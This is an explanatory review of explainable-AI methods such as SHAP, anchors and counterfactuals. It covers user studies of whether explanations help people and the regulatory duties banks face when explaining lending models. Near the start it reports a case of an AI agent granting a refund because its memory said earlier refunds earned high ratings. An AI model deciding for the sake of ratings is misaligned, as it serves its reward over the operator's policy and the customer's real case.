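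Language models generated the answers that this test treats as correct, and people checked samples of them. The agent in the airline and retail conversations was GPT-4.1, whose internal workings are not public, so Tang and colleagues had other models read its transcripts and produce the scores. The results are therefore better evidence of where information came from than of what GPT-4.1 relied on.

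An agent can also reach an acceptable outcome for a bad reason. In *The Why Behind the Action*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that gave a refund to a customer who asked about a delayed parcel. They revealed the agent's history one part at a time and recorded how much each part raised the probability of the refund. The largest rise came from a stored memory that earlier refunds had earned high ratings. They tested the method on eight cases they had constructed, so it is unclear how well it would work on ordinary records.

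The scores also depend on the fixed order in which the history is revealed. As with any single order in the Shapley calculation, the part revealed later gets the credit for a joint effect.

A bigger problem is that these methods hold the rest of the history fixed. Without the memory, the agent might have checked the parcel's location, which would have changed what followed. Deleting the memory from the finished record can't show this, so an engineer would have to restart the agent without it, preferably several times because the agent's choices can vary between runs. Scores also cover only what is in the record, so they can't reveal an omission, such as a policy the agent never looked up.

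Chaduvula and colleagues argue that explaining an agent requires a record of its whole run. They had GPT-5 examine 50 airline tasks for six kinds of error, such as losing track of the state of a booking. The agent succeeded in 37.5% of the runs with that error and 73.5% of those without it. The size of the difference is uncertain because only 16 runs had the error and the paper's counts of failed runs are inconsistent (its percentages imply 19, but it states 22).

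They also used SHAP to explain a small model that predicted success from GPT-5's six judgements. The scores ranked the kinds of error by overall importance but could not locate the mistake in a particular run. This is a weak test of attribution for agents, because they did not apply SHAP to the agent or its records. Still, an engineer investigating one failed booking would do better to start with the log of that run, which lists the tool calls and their results in order, and then use attribution on the step that looks wrong.

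## What people do with explanations

A faithful explanation can still be of no use to the person who reads it. Suppose a loan officer sees the model's estimate for each applicant, with SHAP scores beside it, and makes the final decision. Researchers have measured four outcomes in situations like this:

- Understanding: can the officer predict what the model will do with another applicant?
- Correct decisions: does the officer lend to people who will repay and refuse people who won't?
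- Confidence: how sure is the officer of each decision?
- Noticing errors: does the officer overrule the model when it is wrong?

Studies often measure one of these and draw conclusions about another. Suppose the model is right about 80 applicants in 100. Without explanations, the officer follows it for 70 of those 80 and for 10 of the other 20, and gets 80 decisions right. With explanations, the officer follows it for 78 of the 80 and for 18 of the 20. The officer still gets 80 decisions right, but catches two of the model's mistakes instead of ten.

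### Confidence without accuracy: the 2026 fraud-review study

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues compared showing people explanations from eight variants of Shapley values with showing them no explanation. Their 37 participants completed 3,735 case reviews. For each explained case, they saw the model's risk score, a bar chart of the four features with the largest Shapley scores, and short automatic comments such as "Age value of 70 is high". They chose "risk" or "no risk", rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong, and said whether the explanation was clear or confusing. The software selected the variant at random and did not identify it to participants.

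The results are odds ratios. For accuracy and confidence, a ratio of 1 means the same odds as with no explanation. For clarity, it means as clear as the average explanation.

| Values used for the unknown features | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 |
| Averages | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 |
| Spread evenly over a fixed range | 0.84 | 1.02 | 0.79 |
| Drawn from the population (marginal) | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
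| Drawn from the population, each feature separately | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
| Drawn from similar cases (conditional) | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 |
| Taken from altered cases with a different outcome | 1.02 | 1.55 | 1.25 |
| Drawn from cases with outputs in a chosen range | 0.79 | 1.30 | 0.68 |

No variant reliably improved accuracy. Three raised confidence significantly, with odds ratios of 1.49 to 1.58, and a fourth, at 1.30, was near the usual threshold for significance. If people felt strongly confident in 30% of cases without an explanation, an odds ratio of 1.58 would mean about 40% with one. The paper's abstract overstates the increase in confidence by calling it consistent, because some of the other increases could easily be due to chance.

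Explanations could raise confidence without being accurate. To produce scores quickly, the researchers trained a neural network to approximate each variant. They then compared the network's top-ranked feature with the one from a slower, more careful calculation. For the two variants that raised confidence most, the top features matched only 63% of the time (the conditional variant) and 53% of the time (the variant based on altered cases).

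The standard quality measures were poor guides to both clarity and confidence. Participants found the all-zeros baseline the most confusing, although it had the best deletion score. Explanations that concentrated on a few features were associated with lower confidence, although designers often assume that shorter explanations are easier to use.

The study's accuracy estimates are imprecise. For the variant with the highest odds ratio, the 95% interval runs from about 0.8 to 1.7. If people were right 75% of the time without explanations, this interval would put their accuracy with explanations anywhere from 71% to 84%, so a useful gain remains possible. Only five participants were professional fraud analysts, and only one of the five datasets was about fraud. The others covered maternal health, income and two kinds of credit. Five of the seven authors work for Feedzai, a fraud-detection company,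 which gives them a commercial interest in how people judge such tools, though this result does little to promote them. The fraud data are private, but the researchers published the record of reviews.

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice uncritically. Their results are consistent with this bias but don't demonstrate it, because the paper doesn't report whether explanations made people follow wrong scores more often. Whether extra confidence is welcome also depends on what the explanation is for. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2026) lists winning acceptance for a system and revealing its mistakes among the purposes of explanations. Extra confidence may help a company win acceptance, but it makes mistakes harder to catch if people feel it equally about right and wrong decisions.

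### Predicting what the model will do

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested understanding directly by asking 32 undergraduates to predict a model's outputs. The model judged either whether a person earned over $50,000 or whether a film review was positive. The students made predictions first without explanations and then with them. They had to answer every question, whereas people in the original anchors study could answer "I don't know". The model was wrong in half of the cases, so students couldn't succeed by working out the true answer.

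| Explanation | Change in accuracy, income | Change in accuracy, film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | +11.3 points (± 8.8) | +1.0 (± 9.6) |
| Anchors | +5.0 (± 8.6) | +1.7 (± 9.4) |
| LIME, anchors and two other methods together | +0.3 (± 10.3) | +3.8 (± 11.1) |

Hase and Bansal tested five methods on two datasets. Only LIME on the income data clearly improved the students' accuracy, which started at about 71%. Ten independent comparisons would produce at least one result this strong by chance about 13% of the time. The difference between LIME, which gives scores, and anchors, which gives rules, was well within the margin of error, so the experiment does not show that scores are better than rules. The students' ratings of the explanations did not predict whether their answers would be right.

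A rule doesn't help people predict a model's output for inputs the rule doesn't cover. In one question, the model had classed a review as positive, and the anchor was the single word "bittersweet". The students had to predict the output after several words changed. One of these was "bittersweet", which became "teary", so the rule no longer applied. Similarly, a loan officer can't use "IF missed payment AND high debt THEN decline" to predict what the model will do once the applicant has paid off the debt.

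Rules did better than attributions in a small study of image models. *Beyond Attribution* (2024) compared attributions with sufficient conditions, which are rules adapted from anchors. In the test, 18 graduate students predicted whether the model would give new images the same label as the original. Students given the rules answered slightly more questions, and their answers were more accurate by 8.1 percentage points. The task suits rules, because a sufficient condition identifies other cases that should get the same label. The researchers were also testing their own method, so the result needs independent replication.

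Students may also fail to use information in an explanation. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) replaced the students with a small machine-learning model. After 16 training examples, the model predicted 94% of outputs correctly with LIME, 89% with anchors and 82% with neither. The students scored 82%, 76% and 71% respectively on the corresponding task. Software can use numerical patterns that people would miss, so an explanation may help people much less than it helps a simulated user.

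### Failing to notice a faulty model

Expertise in machine learning doesn't prevent people from misreading explanations. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) gave 11 data scientists a model trained on deliberately damaged income data. Some got SHAP charts, and others got charts from an interpretable additive model, with one curve per feature. Among other changes, the researchers had set the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, which produced a spike in the predictions at that age.

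Only four of the 11 data scientists questioned the spike. One participant said the chart clearly showed the effect of being 38 and concluded that it "makes sense". On average, the data scientists noticed 2.5 of six problems, even though the researchers asked a question about each one and counted any expression of doubt as a success. The participants rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

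Kaur and colleagues surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience. About half saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. These people had less confidence in the model than the others did, but found the explanations about as reasonable. About two-thirds of all respondents thought the model was ready for use, and the rearranged names made no significant difference to this judgement.

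People read the additive model's charts more accurately than the SHAP charts, and with less effort. This partly supports Rudin's preference for interpretable models, although the two groups saw different models as well as different charts. But people can still miss a readable model's mistakes. Kaur and colleagues describe an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which people found models with few features easier to predict. In the same experiment, showing people too much of a model's workings could make them more likely to follow it when it was wrong.

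*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether heatmaps help clinicians detect a model's errors. Clinicians diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases. The Hospitalist reports that 226 clinicians saw the AI's predictions with explanations, which were heatmaps of the chest X-rays, and 231 saw the predictions alone. Some of the models were deliberately biased, such as one that gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over.

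The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that clinicians were about 73% accurate without AI. An accurate model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without heatmaps and 4.4 with them. Biased models lowered it by 11.3 points, and heatmaps did not help clinicians to recover, even when they highlighted something irrelevant, such as low bone density in older patients. A heatmap can show which part of an image the model used, but not what information it took from there, so to spot this fault a clinician had to realise that the highlighted bones revealed the patient's age and that the model was using age to diagnose pneumonia.

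### Rules, scores and counterfactuals in recent decision trials

*Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025) compared rules with scores directly. The 288 participants, most of whom had little experience of lending, decided on eight loan applications. Some worked without AI, some saw only its prediction and confidence, and the rest also saw one of four explanations: SHAP scores, anchors, similar past cases, or counterfactuals showing changes that would reverse the prediction. Participants learned that the AI was 83% accurate, but it was wrong about three of the eight loans.

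No explanation improved accuracy at the study's strict threshold of p < 0.01. Counterfactuals (p = 0.015) and SHAP scores (p = 0.035) came close, while anchors showed no comparable effect. This is weak evidence in favour of scores over rules. The AI's stated confidence had a much clearer influence, with people considerably more likely to agree with a prediction when confidence was high.

A follow-up analysis suggests that counterfactuals helped people resist the AI's mistakes. Cau and Spano's coefficients imply that counterfactuals raised the odds of a correct decision to about 2.4 times the baseline on loans the AI got wrong, but made almost no difference on loans it got right. Yet people found counterfactuals harder to understand than SHAP scores. The test included only three wrong predictions, so the result needs confirming, but it is a reason not to choose an explanation by asking people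 which one they find clearest.

The form of a counterfactual may also matter. A lender could tell an applicant "we would approve the loan if your debt were £3,000", or give a range, such as "between £0 and £4,000". In *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) tested both forms with 236 people who estimated house prices. Other participants got feature scores or no explanation.

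When people could see the AI's estimate, those given ranges made significantly smaller errors than those given no explanation. Feature scores and single-value counterfactuals did not significantly reduce errors. The three kinds of explanation did not differ significantly from one another, so the trial shows only that ranges were better than no explanation, although Röber and colleagues conclude that ranges are clearly superior.

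People with ranges also chose more often to let the AI make the estimate. This was usually sensible, because people tended to make larger errors when they relied on themselves. The effect disappeared when the researchers hid three of the ten features. In a separate task, no group was significantly better at predicting the AI's output. Ranges therefore improved decisions without measurably improving the kind of understanding needed to predict the AI.

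### What makes an explanation useful

Explanations seem to help most when they tell people something they don't already know. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed two earlier experiments with text. All three kinds of explanation improved people's decisions when the task was to detect deception. Performance barely changed when people judged whether a text was positive or negative, a task where explanations added little to what they could already tell. The article recommends first testing people without explanations, then choosing explanations that supply what they lack.

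Medical specialists may gain little from a map showing them where to look. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a SmoothGrad map. The improvement from adding the map was not statistically significant.

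*Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension* (2024) tested explanations of cancer risk with members of the public and medical students. Whether people read an explanation as text or as a chart often made more difference than whether it came from SHAP or from a simpler method that resets one feature at a time to its baseline value. The two methods can give different results. When the declined loan applicant is compared with an applicant who has neither problem, SHAP gives 0.3 for debt and the simpler method gives 0.5.

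*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) counted how many people made more accurate decisions than the AI advising them. When shown only the AI's prediction, 24 of 80 did. The proportion was similar with neutral written explanations but lower with explanations designed to persuade. If the bank uses a language model to turn SHAP scores into prose, it should therefore check that the prose doesn't discourage staff from disagreeing with a wrong prediction.

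A trial can show whether explanations lead people to accept wrong predictions only if it includes some wrong predictions. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports better decisions with explanations, but all the advice in the study was correct, so anything that made people more willing to agree with the AI would have improved their accuracy. A bank that wants its staff to catch the model's errors should include known errors in its tests and report separately how often staff overrule the model when it is wrong and when it is right.

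Asking people for their own judgement may be more effective than explaining the AI's judgement to them. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) tested a procedure that collects human and AI judgements independently and uses a tiebreak when they disagree. The procedure was more accurate than giving people AI advice with an explanation in 11 of 16 comparisons, and less accurate in three. For expert dermatologists, adding explanations to the advice brought no improvement, while the procedure raised accuracy by three percentage points.

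## Defending a model to a supervisor, a court or an affected person

A bank may have to defend its lending model to a supervisor, who wants to know whether the bank understands and controls it, and to refused applicants, who want reasons for the refusal. If an applicant goes to court, a judge may have to decide whether the reasons the bank gave were true. Attributions and rules help with all of these tasks but aren't sufficient for any of them.

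### Bank supervisors

Supervisors ask mostly about the model as a whole. A review by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues for the Financial Stability Institute, part of the Bank for International Settlements, covered guidelines on model risk from authorities in five countries. Few of the guidelines mention explainability, but many of their requirements depend on it. Board members must understand a model well enough to challenge it, developers must document its assumptions, and independent validators must judge whether its design makes sense. The guidelines also call for closer scrutiny of complex models, which are the hardest to explain.

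Global explanations help with this work. A validator who plots SHAP scores for thousands of applicants might see that estimated risk falls as debt rises over part of the range, as it does at lender B, and ask why.

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues list five limitations of explanation techniques. The table adds a check that a bank could run for each.

| Limitation | What can go wrong | A check the bank can run |
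|---|---|---|
| Inaccuracy | The explanation doesn't match how the model reached its output | Change the features it names and run the model again |
| Instability | A small change in the input produces a very different explanation | Explain slightly altered applications and compare the results |
| Failure to generalise | The explanation doesn't hold for a wider population | Measure a surrogate's fidelity for each customer group, and again on later applicants |
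| No ground truth | Nobody has an accepted measure of whether an explanation is correct | Try the method on a model whose workings the bank knows, such as a short formula |
| Misleading interpretation | A wrong explanation looks plausible | Plant a fault in a copy of the model and see whether reviewers find it |

Passing these checks is useful evidence, but it doesn't show that the explanation of a particular refusal is right. A method that works on a short formula may fail on an ensemble of 500 trees.

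Pérez-Cruz and colleagues therefore propose that supervisors accept some models that banks can't fully explain. A bank would first have to justify the model's complexity by showing how much better it performs than simpler models in various scenarios. If the improvement is clear and large, and the model falls only slightly short of the explainability standard, the supervisor could allow it with safeguards. The bank might have to test often whether the outputs stay consistent, let outsiders repeat those tests, monitor the model continuously and strengthen human oversight. It might also need circuit breakers, which stop the model automatically in extreme or unexpected situations, and a plan for withdrawing it quickly. Where a model helps determine how much capital the bank must hold, the supervisor could restrict it to certain kinds of loan or set a minimum for its results.

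Most of these safeguards work even if the bank has misunderstood its model. A circuit breaker, for example, needs no attributions. In the loan example, it could halt automatic approvals if the share of applicants with only high debt doubled from 10% to 20%, because the bank has few past cases of that kind. Human oversight is less dependable, since explanations can make reviewers more confident without making them more accurate.

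### The American guidance of 2026

On 17 April 2026, the US Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2) replaced the 2011 guidance, SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve issued it jointly with the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The agencies expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

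The agencies give explanations a modest role. Validators normally assess whether the theory behind a model is sound, but the agencies suggest that interpretability measures or a comparison with other models may be more practical for some models. When the OCC (2026) adopted the new guidance, it also rescinded a handbook that required banks to decide whether a hard-to-evaluate model was explainable enough for its particular use. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cited that handbook in 2025, so their paper is out of date on this American requirement.

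Readability also has little to do with whether the guidance applies. The agencies exclude rule-based software that is not based on statistical, economic or financial theory. A rule list written by staff may therefore fall outside the guidance, while an equally readable one learned from data probably falls inside it.

Validation also includes outcomes analysis, which compares a model's outputs with what later happened, and monitoring for changes in customers, products or markets. If the bank declines every applicant with both problems, its own data can't show how many of them would have defaulted. It can check its estimates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 against repayments, but not its estimate of 0.8. To test that estimate, the bank would need other lenders' data, records from a time when it lent more freely, or an experiment in which it approves a few of these applicants. SHAP can't test the estimate,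 because its scores only divide the 0.8 among the model's inputs.

The agencies acknowledge that a bank may not receive the code, data or methodology for a vendor's model, but they still expect it to understand the design and monitor the results. LIME, KernelSHAP and anchors are useful here because they need only the model's inputs and outputs. They can't show what data the vendor trained the model on. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates is stricter. According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, banks there must treat a purchased model that they don't fully understand as unfit for purpose.

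SR 26-2 isn't binding, and the agencies say they won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They may still act if poor control of a model leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, which the agencies describe as novel and rapidly evolving.

The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for bank examiners dated 4 November, is aimed mainly at those omitted systems. It uses "super intelligence" as a new name for what the law calls artificial intelligence. Examiners may classify a system's risk by the possible consequences of failure, how much authority the bank has given it, and how closely people supervise it. For example, the OCC says a simple rule-based agent that can start payments could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafts. Being able to read the agent's rules doesn't limit the damage from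 a wrong payment.

Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists explainability as one of nine factors a bank could consider when it classifies a use. The others include whether the bank can reverse a decision and what the system has permission to do. Like SR 26-2, the framework creates no enforceable requirements. Before deployment, a bank may document which actions an agent may take and when a person must step in. A supervisor is likely to learn more about an agent from that documentation and a complete log of its actions than from attribution scores for its last message.

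### Reasons for refused borrowers in the United States

American lenders have a more specific duty to applicants under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it. They must notify an applicant of their decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If they refuse credit, they must give specific reasons or tell the applicant of the right to request them. America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* quotes the rule that a lender can't merely cite its internal standards or the applicant's failure to reach a qualifying score.

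The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) publishes the official interpretation of these rules. Under its *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons must accurately describe factors the lender considered or scored. The lender must disclose every principal reason, though the CFPB thinks more than four are unlikely to help. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so giving "length of residence" as a reason is enough.

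In 2022 the CFPB issued a circular confirming that lenders owe specific reasons even when they use complex algorithms. In a second circular, the CFPB (2023) said that lenders using AI could not pick reasons from the checklist on its sample forms when none of them was accurate. The bureau withdrew both circulars in May 2025. SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* describes the withdrawal as part of a review and not necessarily final.

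The withdrawal removed the CFPB's commentary on AI but left the duty to give reasons in place. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists three changes that took effect on 21 July 2026, and none of them concerns refusal notices. The official interpretation still requires accurate and specific reasons for a refusal and contains no exception for complex models.

A reason code is a standard phrase, such as "delinquent credit obligations", that a lender attaches to one or more features. Regulation B doesn't prescribe a way to derive codes from SHAP scores, but a lender would typically do the following:

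1. Choose the output to explain, the comparison group and the value function, then compute the applicant's scores.
2. Discard features that counted in the applicant's favour.
3. Add up the scores of features that share a code, such as several measures of late payment.
4. Rank the codes and keep up to four.
5. Check that each phrase is true of this applicant and specific enough to be useful.

The choice of comparison group can decide which reason comes first. The CFPB describes two methods and accepts any other that gives results substantially similar to either. In both, the lender compares the applicant's points for each factor with an average. One method uses the average for all applicants, and the other uses the average for only those whose total was at or slightly above the pass mark.

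These methods suit a scorecard, which adds up separate points for each factor. The second bank's model, g = 0.1 + 0.4a + 0.3b, works this way, and each factor's marginal SHAP score is the applicant's points for that factor minus the average for all applicants. In the first bank's model, the two problems interact and have no separate points, so SHAP has to divide their joint effect between them.

The table gives the scores for the declined applicant with both problems. At the first bank, the approved applicants closest to the limit have only a missed payment, with a risk of 0.3. At the second bank, they have only high debt, with a risk of 0.4.

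| Bank and comparison group | Missed payment | High debt | Leading reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| First bank, all applicants | 0.22 | 0.17 | missed payment |
| First bank, those who just passed | 0 | 0.50 | high debt |
| Second bank, all applicants | 0.20 | 0.15 | missed payment |
| Second bank, those who just passed | 0.40 | 0 | missed payment |

Comparing the applicant with people who barely passed gives reasons that are more practical. At the first bank, the applicant learns about the debt, and paying it off would lead to approval. Paying it off would not help at the second bank, whose notice doesn't mention the debt.

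But at the first bank, this comparison leaves out the missed payment, even though the bank would also have approved the loan without it. A court could reasonably see the missed payment as a principal reason that the bank failed to disclose. If "slightly above the pass mark" also included applicants with only high debt, whose risk is 0.2, the average scores would be 0.30 for the missed payment and 0.25 for the debt, and the comparison would include both. The lender should therefore define "slightly above the pass mark" before it sees the results.

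The notice's reasons also depend on the value function. With conditional SHAP, the third bank's notice could list high debt, a factor the bank never scored. A marginal or fixed-baseline value function avoids this error, but with either one, the leading reason can still change when the bank retrains a model with strongly correlated features.

A sufficient reason can be used to check the codes. At the first bank, the only sufficient reason for refusal contains both problems, so a notice that lists only one is probably incomplete. If a policy automatically refuses certain applicants, such as anyone with a past bankruptcy, the lender must disclose the specific factor that triggered the refusal.

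If a loan officer makes the decision, the reasons must come from what the officer reviewed. If a model rates an application as borderline and an officer then refuses it, the refusal notice must draw its reasons from both stages. SHAP scores can't supply the officer's reasons, so the bank needs a record of them made at the time of the decision.

The legal minimum also allows the bank to give "high debt" as a reason without telling the applicant how much debt it would accept, which is the applicant's most practical question. The bank can find out by running the model with several lower debt amounts, and could add the answer to the notice.

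Regulation B also prohibits discrimination, and this part did change in July 2026. Cooley reports that a neutral policy's unequal effect on a protected group no longer breaches the regulation by itself. The regulation still prohibits intentional discrimination, such as designing a neutral criterion as a stand-in for race, and state laws or the Fair Housing Act may still allow claims about unequal effects. A marginal SHAP score of zero for every applicant is good evidence that the model doesn't use a characteristic directly, but it doesn't rule out stand-ins, unequal refusal rates or discriminatory intent. To examine those, an investigator would compare outcomes between groups, test how well the other features predict the characteristic, and read the records of why the developers chose those features.

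### What European law requires

In the leading European case, the European Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her as not creditworthy. The agency told her only that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. According to the Austrian court that referred the case, the score the agency sent her suggested very good credit.

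The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions based solely on automated processing. The European Court of Justice held that this gives them a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, and must let them see which of their data the company used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step meets this standard, and the company must meet it even if its model is complex.

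The court added that it could be enough to tell the customer how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. An attribution doesn't reliably give this information. For the declined loan applicant, the bank should instead run the model again with low debt and report the result. The court left national judges to decide whether such a statement is enough in a given case.

Surrogate rules are risky under this ruling. The rule "We decline applicants who have missed a payment" gives the right decision for this applicant, but it isn't the procedure the first bank applied. "We decline applicants with both a missed payment and high debt" describes the model's decisions correctly. Rudin raised a similar objection to surrogates that match a model's outputs for the wrong reasons.

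The customer also wanted to check the agency's account. An expert for the Austrian court recommended that the agency disclose its formula, the value it had given her for each factor, and a year of scores from the same calculation. The European Court of Justice did not make these disclosures a general requirement. But it held that if a company claims the information is a trade secret or contains other people's data, it must give that information to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much the person may see. A country can't exclude trade secrets from disclosure as a general rule. A judge or a court's expert can therefore compare the company's explanation with the real calculation even when the customer sees only a summary.

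A bank can't avoid these duties just by having an officer approve each result. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the same court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk, including most systems that assess people's creditworthiness. Article 13 requires the provider to make such a system transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output. Under Article 86, a person significantly harmed by a decision can ask that organisation for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it, so borrowers may still rely mainly on the GDPR.

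Most of these duties are not yet in force. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, a July 2026 article in The National Law Review, reports that an amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act from Article 13, but it applies only to systems classified as high-risk, so borrowers probably can't use it before December 2027 either.

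Article 13 covers the vendor's duties to the bank, and Article 86 covers the bank's duties to the borrower. A vendor might satisfy Article 13 with a manual and a tool that produces SHAP values. The bank would still have to explain how its staff used the model's score, which an attribution of the vendor's model doesn't show.

### Explanations in a safety case

Engineers in industries such as rail and nuclear power use safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use and setting. They divide the main claim into smaller ones until a test, an analysis or a record can support each of them.

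This is difficult for machine learning because developers often have no complete specification to test against. Nobody can list the right output for every patient in advance. *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Jia, McDermid, Lawton and Habli, 2022) examines how explanations might help, using the example of a system that advises doctors on when to take patients off a mechanical ventilator. It places the results of explanation methods inside a safety argument and concludes that the methods have a valuable role but are not enough to assure safety by themselves.

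One of the claims such a safety case would need is that the model relies on medically sensible measurements. Attributions for many patients can help check this, because a doctor may notice that the model gives weight to something odd, such as the time a nurse entered a reading. The engineers should then change that feature and rerun the model, since attribution maps can highlight things that hardly affect the output.

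The engineers may also claim that the model works for a particular hospital's patients. A surrogate tree might reveal combinations of measurements that had little training data, but only results from that hospital's patients can support the claim. The engineers also need stress tests with missing readings, faulty sensors and unusually ill patients.

A developer may also claim that doctors will notice the model's errors because they can see an explanation. In Jabbour and colleagues' trial, heatmaps did not help clinicians recover from biased models, which is a strong reason not to accept this claim without evidence. The safety case would need a trial with the intended users, the actual display and some known errors. If the trial fails, the engineers have to reduce the risk another way, such as by blocking the advice for patients outside the range of the training data.

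Explanations are also useful after an accident. If the system recorded its inputs and model version, investigators can rerun the case, see which readings influenced the advice, and search for other patients the same fault may have affected.

In *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices* (2024), the US Food and Drug Administration, Health Canada and the British medicines regulator jointly recommend that manufacturers communicate a device's intended use, development, performance and, where available, its logic. A manufacturer could follow much of this advice without an attribution method, for example by reporting performance for different groups of patients and describing known failures.

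In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency distinguishes the explanations that engineers and accident investigators need from those a pilot needs during a flight. An investigator may have weeks to study attributions for thousands of inputs, but a pilot may have a few seconds and might be better served by a clear warning that the system is outside the conditions it was designed for.

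### When the explainer has an interest in the answer

Engineers who look for a fault in their own model want the explanation to be right. A bank that faces a lawsuit may prefer one that makes the refusal look reasonable. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) call situations like the lawsuit adversarial in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve Their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

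1. The party that provides the explanation and the party that receives it have opposing interests.
2. The provider chooses the method and its settings, and different choices give different explanations.
3. There is usually no correct explanation against which the receiver could test the one on offer.
4. The provider can therefore choose the explanation that suits it, and the receiver can't show that it is wrong.

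They conclude that post hoc explanations are unsuitable for the transparency that the law is meant to secure.

The loan example supports the second step. When the declined applicant is compared with someone who has only a missed payment, 100% of the difference in risk is attributed to the applicant's debt. That share is zero when the comparison is with someone who has only high debt, and 43% when it is with someone who has neither problem. All three are exact Shapley values for the model the bank actually used, so the bank could choose whichever it preferred without stating anything false. A provider can also manipulate the reported explanation.

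A regulator could respond by fixing the output, comparison group, value function and software settings in advance, so that a bank couldn't change them after seeing the results. Regulation B does this only in part, since it allows two comparison groups that can lead to different reasons. A fixed method makes explanations comparable between banks and leaves the banks much less choice. But it won't suit every question, and with some required baselines the first two banks would still have to report identical scores. A bank could also still choose, from several equally accurate models, the one whose explanations looked best.

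Giving an outside expert access to the model is a better answer to the third step. A court's expert can settle whether "We would have approved you with low debt" is true by running the model once, but can't test "Your debt accounted for 43% of the difference" without agreement on a baseline. The bank can still choose which true statement to make, for example by mentioning the debt and not the missed payment, but the expert can test the alternatives too.

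For this to work, the bank must keep the version of the model that made the decision, the exact inputs and any rules that the bank applied afterwards. The expert also needs a way to confirm that the bank used the stored model, such as reproducing a sample of past decisions. Without these records, even an honest bank may be unable to defend a refusal from two years ago.

Bordt and colleagues' argument is therefore strongest against attributions that a company selects and the recipient can't check. It is much weaker where an authority can run the model, and it doesn't apply to engineers debugging their own system, because they have no reason to prefer a flattering answer.

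### Evidence for each of the five questions

The table matches the five questions that someone defending a model may face with the evidence that can answer them.

| Question | What attributions supply | What rules supply | Other evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why this output? | Each feature's share of the difference from a stated baseline | Conditions that lead to the same decision, always or nearly always | The stored inputs and model version, and the officer's own reasons if a person decided |
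| What change would alter it? | Features worth trying, but no reliable prediction of the result | Contrastive reasons name the features to change, but not the values | Direct what-if queries, which run the model on a changed application |
| Does the model use something it should not? | Scores for many varied cases can expose a suspicious feature | A solver can sometimes check whether a feature appears in any sufficient reason | Runs that change only that feature, comparisons of outcomes between groups, and tests for stand-ins |
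| Will it hold under new conditions? | The features on which the estimates depend most, and so which changes to watch | Combinations of features to test, though a surrogate's fidelity may change with the population | Stress tests on rare cases, outcomes for new cases, monitoring and circuit breakers |
| Can an outsider check the answer? | Only with access to the model, the baseline and the settings | Anyone can apply the rule, but checking its precision or guarantee takes access to the model | Access for a supervisor, court or auditor, complete records, and methods fixed in advance |
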